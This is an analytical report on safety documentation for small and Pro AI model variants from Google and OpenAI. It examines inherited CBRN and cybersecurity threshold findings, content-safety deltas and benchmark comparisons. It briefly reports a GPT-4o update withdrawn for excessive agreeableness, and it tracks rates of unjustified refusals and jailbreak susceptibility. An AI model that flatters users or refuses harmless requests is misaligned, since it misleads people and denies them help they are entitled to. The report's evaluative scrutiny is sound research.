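Only the CBRN alert was new to the Gemini 3 line. In February, Google DeepMind had judged that 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the one for CBRN. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the first Google model to reach the cybersecurity threshold. An older model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the CBRN alert threshold in 2025. Google could not at first rule out that it had also reached the CCL itself, but further analysis showed that it had not. Google then revised its framework to focus more on real-world harm, and under the revised version Google DeepMind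 placed 3 Pro below the CBRN alert threshold.

The new alert casts some doubt on the July card for 3.6 Flash, in which Google judged that the model was not materially better than 3.1 Pro in the domains covered by its framework. Its successor, 3.7 Flash, then reached a CBRN alert threshold that 3.1 Pro had not. The most likely explanation is that 3.7 Flash was better than 3.6 Flash (it scored 82.1 per cent on LABBench2, a test of biology research tasks, against 76.1 for 3.6 Flash). The framework had also changed between the two assessments, which may have affected the result. But 3.6 Flash may already have been at or close to the threshold, and its card has no CBRN results that would show whether it was.

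The September card for 3.8 Flash relies entirely on this assessment. Its reference model was at the alert threshold in two domains, so the safety buffer was used up in both. After 3.1 Pro reached the cybersecurity alert threshold, Google reported an extra cybersecurity test for each new Flash model that relied on 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind reports no extra test in either domain for 3.8 Flash and says only that its assessments found no material increase. The index dates the two cards 20 days apart, so a large jump in ability is unlikely. But Google presents 3.8 Flash as an advance in software engineering, a skill closely related to finding and exploiting software flaws.

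### Content safety as a difference from the last model

Google runs its content-safety tests anew on every model, which it does not do with its assessments of severe risks. The tests are automated and check whether answers break Google's safety policies, in English, in other languages and in response to images. Google also measures the tone of refusals and how often the model refuses harmless requests. It reports each result only as a percentage-point difference from the previous model. Lower is better for every measure except tone.

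| Model | Compared with | Text | Several languages | Images | Tone | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Flash | 2.5 Flash | -3.1 | +0.1 | -2.3 | +3.8 | -10.4 |
| 3.5 Flash | 3 Flash | -3.9 | -2.6 | 0 | +8.9 | +0.8 |
| 3.6 Flash | 3.5 Flash | -1.35 | -5.45 | 0 | -3.31 | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | -0.48 | 0 | -0.47 | +0.84 |
| 3.8 Flash | 3.7 Flash | -0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +0.2 | +1.1 |

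Google warns in each card that it has refined the tests and updated the prompts, and that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. The figures in a column therefore can't reliably be added up. The last four multilingual figures sum to -3.13, but 3.8 Flash may not break the policies about three points less often than 3 Flash did.

Let $v_n(M)$ be the violation rate of model $M$ on the version of the test used for card $n$. The card reports $d_n = v_n(M_n) - v_n(M_{n-1})$. For two cards in a row, the sum is

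$$d_1 + d_2 = \big[v_2(M_2) - v_1(M_0)\big] + \big[v_1(M_1) - v_2(M_1)\big]$$

The second bracket is the change in the middle model's score caused only by changing the test. It is zero if both tests give that model the same score, but Google does not publish the scores needed to check this. The first bracket compares the newest model's score on one test with the oldest model's score on another, so it does not isolate the difference between the models either.

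Readers can infer a little about absolute levels from the differences. A violation rate can't be negative, so if 3.8 Flash's rate was 5.4 points higher than its predecessor's, it must have been at least 5.4 per cent on the September test, but it could also have been 30 per cent. A customer who serves users in Hindi or Portuguese would want to know which figure is closer, and whether the increase affected all languages or only a few.

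Google DeepMind describes this increase as a slight regression. Two months earlier, it had described a decrease of nearly the same size as an improvement in multilingual safety. It also says that staff reviewed flagged answers by hand and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. This may well be true of the multilingual result, but the same sentence appears in all the small models' cards, and they give no separate figures for the September increase.

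### Following the training data back

The Flash cards also refer readers to earlier cards for much of their other content. A reader looking for a description of 3.8 Flash's training data has to open six documents. The 3.8 Flash card refers to the 3.7 Flash card, which refers to 3.6 Flash, then 3.5 Flash, then 3 Flash, and finally Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), in which Google promised more information about training data than in its earlier cards.

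The last card in the chain of references is also too old to describe all the training data. Google published it in November 2025 but gives March 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, adding that the knowledge of 3.7 and 3.8 Flash may end in January 2025 in some domains. At least some of the training data must therefore be newer than that card, and none of the cards in between explains what Google added.

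Repeating the description would take little space. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card*, from the previous generation, has its own short passage on training data. It lists web documents, code, images, audio and video for pre-training, and instruction data, human preferences and tool-use data for post-training. The information is general, but readers can find it without turning to another model's card.

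Copying text from one card to the next has also introduced mistakes. In the 3 Flash card, Google DeepMind refers to the training data of "Gemini 3 Pro Image", a different model. The tables for 3.7 and 3.8 Flash compare each model with its immediate predecessor, but a footnote on tone still gives 3 Flash as the baseline. These errors are small, but the footnote makes it unclear what the tone scores mean.

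### Google's case and what readers cannot check

Google has the same practical reasons as OpenAI not to repeat every test. It released these seven small models in less than nine months, and a full assessment can involve CBRN experts, outside testers and studies of how a model influences people. Besides running automated tests, Google had specialist teams outside the development group test each small model by hand, and required each model to meet child safety requirements for launch. The manual tests also looked for problems that Google's strict policies don't cover and, from 3.5 Flash onwards, compared the new model with 3.1 Pro.

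Google assessed 3.7 Flash in full, which shows that it does not exempt a model just because it is small. Google DeepMind also links to a separate safety report on the model. This goes further than the policy Fortune reported in 2025, when a Google spokesperson said the company would publish a more complete safety report "once per model family". A critic quoted by Fortune feared that Google would stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, which can behave very differently from the original.

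The main weakness is that Google does not publish the evidence for "no material increase". The 3.6 Flash card doesn't include which tests Google used for this judgement in each domain, how the model scored or how large an increase would have led to a full assessment. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the result was clear or close.

The evidence on the reference model is limited too. The cards for four of the small models rely on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 3.1 Pro card lists brief findings in a table and refers readers to the report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, for details. Mowshowitz complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google had run the safety tests but provided only a quick summary.

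Google DeepMind's card for 3.6 Flash states that the model has no material increase in performance over 3.1 Pro in any of the domains in Google's framework, which include machine-learning research. The same card reports that 3.6 Flash scored 63.9 per cent on MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, and 3.1 Pro scored 42.6 per cent. Both statements could be correct, because Google assessed 3.1 Pro's machine-learning research ability with a different benchmark, RE-Bench. But the card gives no RE-Bench score for 3.6 Flash and does not explain why a lead of 21 points on MLE-Bench is immaterial.

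## Variants released with a thin, late or missing card

Google publishes a card for each of its Flash models, though much of each card refers to other cards. Other developers released some variants with no card, or published the safety results weeks after the model. Critics tend to call the card missing in all of these cases, but a customer is much better off when another model's card covers the variant than when no card does.

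The table lists the main cases from April 2025 to November 2026. The entry for xAI's two Grok 4.20 models relies on *Model System Cards* (2026), a list of safety documents compiled in July by Ask Sage, a company that resells access to AI models.

| Model | Release | Safety document | Status | Developer's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | April 2025 | Results on an OpenAI web page, May 14, 2025 | No card; late results | Not a frontier model |
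| GPT-4.1 nano | April 2025 | None named in OpenAI's May announcement | No card | Not a frontier model (said of GPT-4.1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Preview in April 2025, general release by late June | Own card, latest version June 26, 2025 | Own card, possibly late; relies on 2.5 Pro for severe risks | Less capable than 2.5 Pro |
| o3-pro | June 10, 2025 | o3 system card | Another card covers it | Same underlying model |
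| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | None of its own | No separate card | None stated explicitly |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | None of its own; card for GPT-5.4 Thinking on the same day | No separate card | None stated explicitly |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 17, 2026 | Appendix to the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, same day | Another card covers it, with separate results | Not applicable |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2026 | No section in the GPT-5.4 Thinking card | Apparently no card | None known |
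| Grok 4.20, Reasoning and Fast | By July 2026 | None, according to Ask Sage | Unconfirmed | None known |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Apparently a model card | Form unconfirmed | Not applicable |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | One shared card | One card covers both | Same underlying model |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | One shared card | One card covers both, with separate ratings | Not applicable |

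### GPT-4.1 and the page that replaced a card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions to programmers in April 2025 without a system card. It told the press that GPT-4.1 would not get a separate card because it was not a frontier model, meaning one among the most capable. Reece (2025), an OpenAI customer commenting on TechCrunch's report, did not want to overreact but found the omission "a little concerning". He valued the transparency of system cards even if they "don't paint a perfect picture".

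On May 14, a month after programmers began building products on the GPT-4.1 models, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini to ChatGPT. Paying users got GPT-4.1, and free users were switched to GPT-4.1 mini after reaching their GPT-4o limit. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* said that both models had gone through "standard safety evaluations" and referred readers to the company's new Safety Evaluations Hub for the results. The notes did not mention GPT-4.1 nano.

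Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* lists the hub's four sections as harmful content, jailbreaks, hallucinations and how well models follow instructions. None covers dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* noted that OpenAI runs the tests and decides which results to share, though this is also true of most of a system card.

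eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025) reported that GPT-4.1 scored 0.99 for avoiding unsafe answers and 0.96 against jailbreaks written by people, but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test. It also reported that o3 and GPT-4o mini resisted such attacks better. A company that replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 in a public chatbot in April would have made the chatbot easier to jailbreak in at least this way, and OpenAI did not publish the result until May.

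### Is "not a frontier model" a good reason?

OpenAI's reason is sound in principle if system cards exist to report new severe risks, because a model weaker than one already tested is unlikely to introduce any. OpenAI presented GPT-4.1 as a specialised coding model and an alternative to o3 and o4-mini for "simpler, everyday coding needs", not as its most capable model.

But a model can be behind the frontier overall and still be an advance in one field. eWeek reported that GPT-4.1 scored 21.4 points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software engineering, a skill close to hacking. Whether a model is at the frontier also depends on its contemporaries, while capability thresholds are fixed. OpenAI later judged its small model GPT-5.4 mini to be about as capable in biology as GPT-5, which it had treated as High seven months earlier. To rule out a severe risk, a developer therefore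 needs to compare the model's scores with the threshold, and it could publish those scores in a few lines.

A model's lack of frontier capability doesn't justify omitting its card if cards are also meant to tell customers how a product behaves. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model overly agreeable. In June, it withdrew a new version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. OpenAI had meant only to improve the length of the answers. Neither fault depended on frontier capability. Many users of a small model also didn't choose it, such as the free ChatGPT users whom OpenAI moved to GPT-4.1 mini.

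A full card for every change would be excessive, though. OpenAI updated its everyday "Instant" models several times in the first half of 2026, often only to adjust their tone. A web page with current results for every model could serve customers better than a card that describes a model only at launch. The hub was a reasonable way to report behaviour, but for GPT-4.1 it came a month late, and on severe risks it gave readers only OpenAI's assurance.

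### The appendix on GPT-5.4 mini

By contrast, OpenAI documented GPT-5.4 mini, part of its next generation of small models, in an appendix to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). The card came out on March 5, and OpenAI added the appendix on March 17, the day GPT-5.4 mini launched. Readers could easily overlook it because the card's title names another model. The appendix gives results for forbidden content, simulated conversations with users in distress, control over the chain of thought, and dangerous capabilities.

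The GPT-5.4 mini card omits many tests that OpenAI reports for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It gives no separate results for jailbreaks, prompt injection, harmful images, health answers, bias or accidental deletion of a user's data. This matters because GPT-5.4 mini was the reasoning model on the Free and Go plans. It was also the fallback for paying customers who had used up their GPT-5.4 Thinking allowance, and those customers could not select it or see it in the list of models.

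OpenAI rated GPT-5.4 Thinking High in biology and cybersecurity but placed mini below High in every category. Its long explanation for the biology rating compared mini with GPT-5 instead of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and argued that GPT-5 had not been High after all. It cited a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology tasks in a real laboratory. One group had internet access, and the other also had leading AI models, including GPT-5 in the later part of the study. In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the main test, a series of steps used to build a virus from genetic material, compared with 6.6 per cent in the group without it.

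OpenAI called this compelling evidence that GPT-5 was below the threshold. That seems a little strong, because so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. An estimate that pooled the tasks put performance with AI at 1.42 times that of the control group, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no benefit and a large one.

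The second step of the argument is that mini is no more dangerous than GPT-5. OpenAI compared the two models on four tests. It also calculated mini's scores with every refusal counted as a correct answer, since an attacker might get past the refusals.

| Biology test | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 mini, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 41.91% | 46.5% | 47.0% |
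| Questions on published protocols | 36.73% | 33.64% | 34.24% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 74.33% | 71.67% | 77.77% |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 32.75% | 31.91% | 33.11% |

Mini was behind GPT-5 on three tests as scored, but ahead on three when refusals counted as correct. The scores support OpenAI's description of the two models as closely comparable, but don't show that GPT-5 is an upper bound for mini. The rating therefore depends heavily on the laboratory trial.

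The appendix gives cybersecurity results in a table, with no explanation. Mini solved 81.32 per cent of the capture-the-flag challenges, against 88.23 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and scored 83.33 per cent against 86.27 on CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications. The gaps are small, but GPT-5.4 Thinking is rated High and mini is not. OpenAI explains in the main card that a model must do very well on both of these tests, and on a simulated attack on a whole network, to be rated High. GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 73.33 per cent of the network attack scenarios. The appendix gives no result for mini, so readers can't tell whether this test kept it below High.

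The family also includes GPT-5.4 nano, which has no section in the GPT-5.4 card. Ask Sage still lists it as covered by the "Parent GPT-5.4 Card" and calls this the correct document, "not a gap". That description fits GPT-5 nano, which has results in the GPT-5 card. For GPT-5.4 nano, Ask Sage's link leads to tests of two larger models, with no statement from OpenAI that the results apply to nano.

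### Pro models with no card of their own

GPT-5.4 Pro, by contrast, is stronger than the model in the card. In March 2026, Parv Mahajan and a co-author objected in a forum post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art). They argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research, and that OpenAI had published no safety tests of it. They had noticed the gap by accident when they ran GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, at a cost of $6,000. Pro did much better than they expected, and they could find no official results to compare with theirs.

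They later corrected the post after readers pointed out that a Pro model is probably the Thinking model using extra computation to produce several lines of reasoning and select the best. OpenAI had disclosed this arrangement for earlier models. When it launched o3-pro in June 2025, it wrote that full safety details were in the o3 card because the two used "the same underlying model". OpenAI was just as explicit about gpt-5-thinking-pro in the GPT-5 card, but the readers cited no such statement about GPT-5.2 Pro or GPT-5.4 Pro.

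Using the same weights does not guarantee the same ability. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ on each attempt. If it makes $n$ independent attempts and always selects a correct answer when there is one, its chance of success is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a probability $p = 0.3$ of being correct and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n = 8$ is correct is 94 per cent. The real gain is smaller, because attempts at the same question tend to fail in similar ways and the best answer is not always selected. Results in mathematics suggest the gain can still be substantial. *GPT-5.4 Is a Substantial Upgrade* quotes a score of 38 per cent for GPT-5.4 Pro on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems. The standard model, at its highest reasoning effort, also reached 38 per cent when it had ten attempts at each problem.

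Testers can therefore estimate some of Pro's ability by giving the standard model more attempts, and OpenAI does this on some tests. In the GPT-5.4 card, a capture-the-flag challenge counts as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, and the score for tacit laboratory knowledge uses the consensus of 32 attempts. The other three biology tests allow only one attempt, so they may understate what Pro can do.

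OpenAI had recognised this problem with GPT-5. It repeated only its biology safety tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro. Mahajan and the co-author quote OpenAI's explanation that parallel computation can raise scores and that the standard model was close to the High threshold. They acknowledge that OpenAI may also have run biology tests on GPT-5.4 Pro without publishing the results.

The missing tests probably made little difference to GPT-5.4 Pro's rating. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in biology and cybersecurity, so a better score from Pro would have mattered only if it indicated Critical ability. In AI self-improvement, OpenAI saw no plausible chance that the standard model was High. The post also described catastrophic risk from Pro as very unlikely, largely because of OpenAI's safeguards. It was mainly concerned with how far dangerous abilities had advanced, which GPT-5.4 Thinking's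 scores could only partly show.

OpenAI could have answered much of the criticism in a sentence or two. The policy researcher Miles Brundage said of o3-pro that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because the results would hardly differ, "they should just say that". OpenAI gave this kind of explanation for GPT-5, and apparently again for GPT-5.5. A commentary titled *GPT-5.5 System Card* quotes OpenAI as saying that it tested GPT-5.5 Pro separately "in certain cases", where parallel computation could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. This explains why most of the results come from the standard model, though readers still have to trust OpenAI's choice of exceptions.

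### Gemini 2.5 Flash between preview and release

Developers could use a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash starting in April 2025. Google last updated its *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) on June 26, for the general release. The card mentions earlier versions but does not date them, so it does not show whether preview users had to wait for a card, or for how long. For severe risks, Google relied on tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, making the same "less capable" argument that it later made for Gemini 3 Flash.

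The card includes safety results for both the April preview and the final model, each measured against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Lower is better.

| Change in policy violations, in percentage points | April preview | Final release |
|---|---|---|
| Text | +4.1 | +8.7 |
| Several languages | -0.49 | +1.55 |
| Images | +9.6 | +12.9 |

All three results were worse in the final release. Google explained that it had trained the model to follow instructions more closely and to answer prompts that earlier models might have wrongly refused. As in its later cards, it said most of the violations were either false positives or not egregious, and that the real ones were concentrated in requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mainly in creative writing. Even so, a children's publisher that had approved the preview for an app would have needed the new figures. A card for the preview would have been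 out of date within about two months, though the model's name had barely changed.

### Shared cards in late 2026

In October and November 2026, several variants shared a card with a related model or received their own update. The October 7 update for GPT-6 Sol and Luna includes an alignment section that reports tests of whether the models obey restrictions, respect warnings and avoid deceiving users. OpenAI had left the alignment chapter out of its August update for GPT-5.6, so customers of the newer small models have more information about alignment.

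OpenAI also used one card for GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol but rated them separately, so readers can see where their official risk levels differ. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both are rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, but only Astra is rated High in AI self-improvement.

Anthropic, by contrast, published one card for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that they are the same underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. One set of capability tests is therefore enough for both. Any result with safeguards switched on has to be labelled with the product tested, because Fable may block a request that Mythos answers.

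### Counting the missing cards

Ask Sage's July 2026 list comes closest to a count that treats variants separately. It covers about 50 models and marks six as having "no formal card": GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions, the Reasoning and Fast versions of Grok 4.20, and FLUX 2 Pro, an image model from Black Forest Labs. For the Grok models, it lists the cards for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4 Fast as the closest available, so xAI had documented at least one earlier Fast model separately.

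The count is only a rough guide. Ask Sage lists the models it can supply, not everything that developers have released, and it records whether a document exists without assessing its contents. It assumes that the parent card covers GPT-5.4 nano, so it doesn't label that model "no formal card". Grok 4.1 Fast doesn't have the label either, although its link leads to xAI's technical documentation. Conversely, xAI's site may have a card for Grok 4.20 that Ask Sage doesn't list.

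Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an independent project, turns developers' model cards into trading cards so that people can compare models and find gaps in the safety evidence. It has separate entries for some variants, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Glimmer, a model that Meta released with downloadable weights in August 2026. The Muse Glimmer entry suggests that Meta published some form of card for it, but does not show whether the tests were on Muse Glimmer itself or on one of Meta's larger Muse Spark models. This matters especially for a downloadable model, because anyone who runs it on their own computers does so without the filters that Meta can place around a model it hosts.

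## Is a smaller model always less capable than the flagship?

Developers who skip dangerous-capability tests on a small model usually assume that the flagship would have done at least as well on them. This assumption is often true within one generation but is less reliable when the small model is newer than the flagship.

### The argument for inheriting a capability result

The argument applies to one risk domain, $d$, at a time. As with Google's Flash models, $c_A$ is the reference model's ability (here the flagship's), $c_B$ is the variant's ability and $T$ is the threshold.

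1. The flagship is below the threshold: $c_A(d) < T(d)$.
2. The variant is no more capable than the flagship: $c_B(d) \le c_A(d)$.
3. Therefore the variant is below the threshold: $c_B(d) < T(d)$.

The conclusion follows from the two premises as long as both concern the same domain. Suppose the cybersecurity threshold is 50 points and the flagship scores 40. A variant with lower general ability could still score 55 if its developer had trained it heavily on code. A developer therefore can't establish the second premise with an average over many benchmarks.

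If the flagship is above the threshold, a weaker variant could be above or below it. If the flagship scores 70, for example, the variant could score 65 or 30. Sol's High rating in biology therefore did not settle the ratings of Terra and Luna, and OpenAI had to test them too. Sol was below the Critical level, so if Terra and Luna are less capable than Sol, they are below it as well. A developer can also give a variant the flagship's high rating as a precaution. If that rating is too high, users face unnecessary restrictions, but the variant still has the safeguards it needs.

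The first premise is also hard to establish. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on capability, because better prompting, further training or different tools might draw out more. A flagship could therefore score below the threshold even though its ability is above it, and a variant could then exceed the threshold without being more capable than the flagship.

### How small gains add up

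A developer may allow the variant a small lead, as Google does when it finds "no material increase". Suppose each release is at most $e$ better than the one before it in a given domain, and the developer fully tested only the original model, with ability $c_0$. After $k$ releases,

$$c_k \le c_{k-1} + e \le \dots \le c_0 + ke$$

The rule therefore permits a total gain of $k$ times $e$. If the original model was 12 points below the threshold and $e$ is 3 points, the first three releases will stay below it, but the fourth could reach it. This is the worst case, since some releases may improve less or get worse.

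Google's published scores show how this could happen. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Google DeepMind reported 49.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, 55.1 per cent for 3.5 Flash and, two months later, 58.7 per cent for 3.6 Flash. A rule allowing gains of up to six points per release would have permitted both increases, of 5.5 and 3.6 points, although they total 9.1 points. SWE-Bench Pro is not one of Google's risk tests. Google avoided this problem by comparing both newer models with 3.1 Pro, which keeps the permitted gain at $e$.

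### Terra's lead on one biology test

OpenAI used four biology tests to assess the three models in the GPT-5.6 family against the High threshold. Sol scored highest on three of the tests, and the mid-sized Terra scored highest on the fourth. The standard errors in the table are calculated from the scores and the numbers of questions.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Highest score in the family | Standard error, in points |
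|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 | 31% | Sol, 55.5% | 2.7 |
| Questions on published protocols | 108 | 54% | Sol, 43.5% | 4.8 |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 60 | 80% | Terra, 84.1% | 4.7 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | Sol, 48.0% | 4.0 |

The tacit-knowledge test consists of multiple-choice questions about things that people normally learn only by working in a laboratory or talking to those who do. With a score of $p$ on $n$ questions, the standard error is

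$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.841 \times 0.159}{60}} \approx 0.047$$

or about 4.7 percentage points. The approximate 95 per cent interval for Terra therefore runs from 75 to 93 per cent. Terra is 4.1 points above the threshold, less than one standard error, so another 60 questions of the same kind could easily have put it below. By contrast, Sol's virology score is about nine standard errors above its threshold.

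The test is also too short to rank similar models reliably. If Sol's true score were three points higher than Terra's and the two models' errors were independent, Terra would still score higher about a third of the time. The real chance is probably lower, because both models answered the same questions and would have tended to miss the same ones.

Refusals also complicate the comparison because OpenAI counted them as correct, as it did in one set of GPT-5.4 mini's scores. This can raise a score substantially. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 65 per cent without the adjustment and 83.8 per cent with it. Terra could therefore have overtaken Sol by refusing more questions, without knowing more about laboratory work.

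OpenAI suggests another explanation. Even Terra scored lower than the older GPT-5.5, and OpenAI thinks this may be due to noise and saturation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "saturation" to mean that many models score close to the maximum on a benchmark.

Terra's lead is therefore not good evidence that it knows more biology than Sol, but it does mean this test can't show that Terra knows less. If Sol had been just below the threshold, this result would have given OpenAI no basis for assuming that Terra was below it too.

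The evidence that the smaller models are less capable is much stronger in cybersecurity. Sol scored 96.7 per cent on the capture-the-flag challenges, followed by Terra and then Luna. The order was similar on ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Sol did best, Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, and Luna performed about as well as GPT-5.4.

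These results support OpenAI's decision to extend Sol's below-Critical finding to Terra and Luna, although the long attack test also requires skills that short challenges barely test. OpenAI found that Sol's main weakness in the long test was judgement, such as deciding which flaws deserved more work. A smaller model could have better judgement than Sol, but that seems unlikely because it did worse on the component skills.

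### A newer Flash against an older Pro

Comparisons across generations are riskier, because training methods improve. The table compares two of Google's Flash models with 3.1 Pro, the reference model for their severe-risk assessments. It uses the figures Google DeepMind published in July 2026 where available, and those from May otherwise. A dash means the July table has no score for that test.

| Benchmark | 3.1 Pro | 3.5 Flash | 3.6 Flash |
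|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (long software tasks) | 12% | 37% | 49% |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 42.6% | 49.7% | 63.9% |
| GDPVal-AA v2 (office and professional work, Elo rating) | 965 | 1349 | 1421 |
| MCP Atlas (work across several tools) | 78.2% | 83.6% | – |
| Finance Agent v2 (financial analysis) | 43.0% | 57.9% | – |
| Long documents, 128,000 tokens | 84.9% | 77.3% | 91.8% |
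| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 44.4% | 40.2% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 77.1% | 72.1% | – |

Gemini 3.6 Flash was much better than 3.1 Pro at long coding tasks, although its name suggests a weaker model. It solved about four times as many DeepSWE tasks. It also led by 456 points on GDPVal-AA, which on the usual Elo scale means judges would prefer its work about 93 per cent of the time. It was also cheaper, at $1.50 per million input tokens against $2.00.

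The results for 3.5 Flash are more mixed. It scored higher than 3.1 Pro on tests of tool use and long tasks, but lower on academic questions, abstract puzzles and long documents. Neither model's results are therefore an upper bound for the other's in every area.

Even the reference model's score can change from one card to the next. On Terminal-bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Google gave 3.1 Pro 70.3 per cent in May and 73.8 per cent in July, although it named the same test set-up both times. The score for 3.5 Flash stayed at 76.2 per cent, so its lead shrank from 5.9 to 2.4 points. A developer with a strict threshold for a "material" increase in capability could reach different decisions from these two comparisons.

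Google DeepMind acknowledges that 3.6 Flash "excels at agents and coding" but says that only the domains in its safety framework matter. This argument is logically sound, because a model can get better at preparing spreadsheets without getting better at helping someone make a pathogen. For coding, which is closer to a risk domain, Google also had the result from its extra cybersecurity test.

The reply is less convincing for machine-learning research, one of the framework's domains. MLE-Bench consists of competitions in which a model has to design, build and train machine-learning systems. OpenAI developed the benchmark and uses a revised version as one of its tests of AI self-improvement. If Google used the original 75 competitions, 3.6 Flash's 21-point lead is more than two and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

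MLE-Bench covers only part of AI research, though. Its competitions supply a defined problem, a dataset and a scoring method, while researchers have to decide what is worth studying and whether a result means anything. A model could get much better at the competitions and still be unable to run a research project. The MLE-Bench lead is therefore weak evidence that 3.6 Flash was close to Google's critical level, but fairly strong evidence that it had improved at skills relevant to AI research.

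### When the small model got the higher rating

In at least one case, a small model received a higher risk rating than a larger one. In January 2025, OpenAI released o3-mini, a fast model that was particularly good at coding. According to OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* (2025), it was the company's first model to reach Medium risk for autonomy, on a scale from Low to Critical. OpenAI's larger reasoning model, o1, had not reached Medium, so applying its rating to o3-mini would have understated the smaller model's risk by one level.

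The rating relied mainly on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems. The result depended heavily on the tools OpenAI gave the model:

| Model | Tools | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | Agentless, a publicly available set-up | 48% |
| o3-mini | Agentless | 39% |
| o3-mini, a slightly different version | OpenAI's internal tools for editing and debugging | 61% |

When both models used Agentless, o3-mini scored nine points lower than o1, but with OpenAI's internal tools it scored 13 points higher than o1 had with Agentless. OpenAI reported no result for o1 with the internal tools, so the comparison doesn't show that o3-mini was the better programmer. But a developer that had compared them only with Agentless would have concluded that o3-mini was weaker, and might have skipped the test that led to the Medium rating.

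The models' ranking varied across the other tests. With ten attempts per competition, the older o1-preview won at least a bronze medal in 37 per cent of the MLE-bench competitions, over ten percentage points more than o3-mini. On questions requiring expert knowledge of nuclear and radiological threats, o3-mini did about 10 per cent worse than o1. But on tacit laboratory knowledge, the version of o3-mini without safety training scored highest, at 68 per cent, although OpenAI considered the models roughly equal.

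The model also scored zero when asked to reproduce code changes by OpenAI's engineers. OpenAI suspects that it failed partly because it kept trying to use a tool that did not exist. The score may reflect the test set-up more than the model's programming ability, and a developer should not use such a score to show that a variant is weak.

### How well general ability predicts dangerous ability

General benchmarks would be a cheap substitute for dangerous-capability tests if both ranked models in the same order. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests they often do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

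*One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variation in frontier models' scores. The remaining variation, roughly a fifth, matters most when two models are close. If it consists of independent strengths and weaknesses specific to each benchmark, a variant half a standard deviation behind its flagship in general ability will still outscore it on about a quarter of benchmarks. A variant two standard deviations behind will almost never do so.

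The published correlations may make it look safer than it is to assume that a flagship's results apply to its variants. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with sparse data over a long period show higher correlations, because models separated by years differ on almost any task. A flagship and a variant released a few months apart may be much closer in capability, which would make it harder to predict which one will do better on a given task.

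Some of the remaining variation also seems to follow a pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second, much smaller and only borderline significant factor that separates models with strong agentic skills from those better at vision and mathematics. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that a single capability score predicts benchmark results well, but cautions that one model may be better at coding and another at understanding images.

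Few of these benchmarks measure dangerous abilities, so the correlations are only indirect evidence about biology or hacking. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which includes cybersecurity, tests whether AI judges can predict a new model's ability by comparing its answers on saturated benchmarks with those of earlier reference models. The judges' predictions were most accurate in coding and cybersecurity, and they did not get significantly worse as the new model's lead over the strongest reference model grew.

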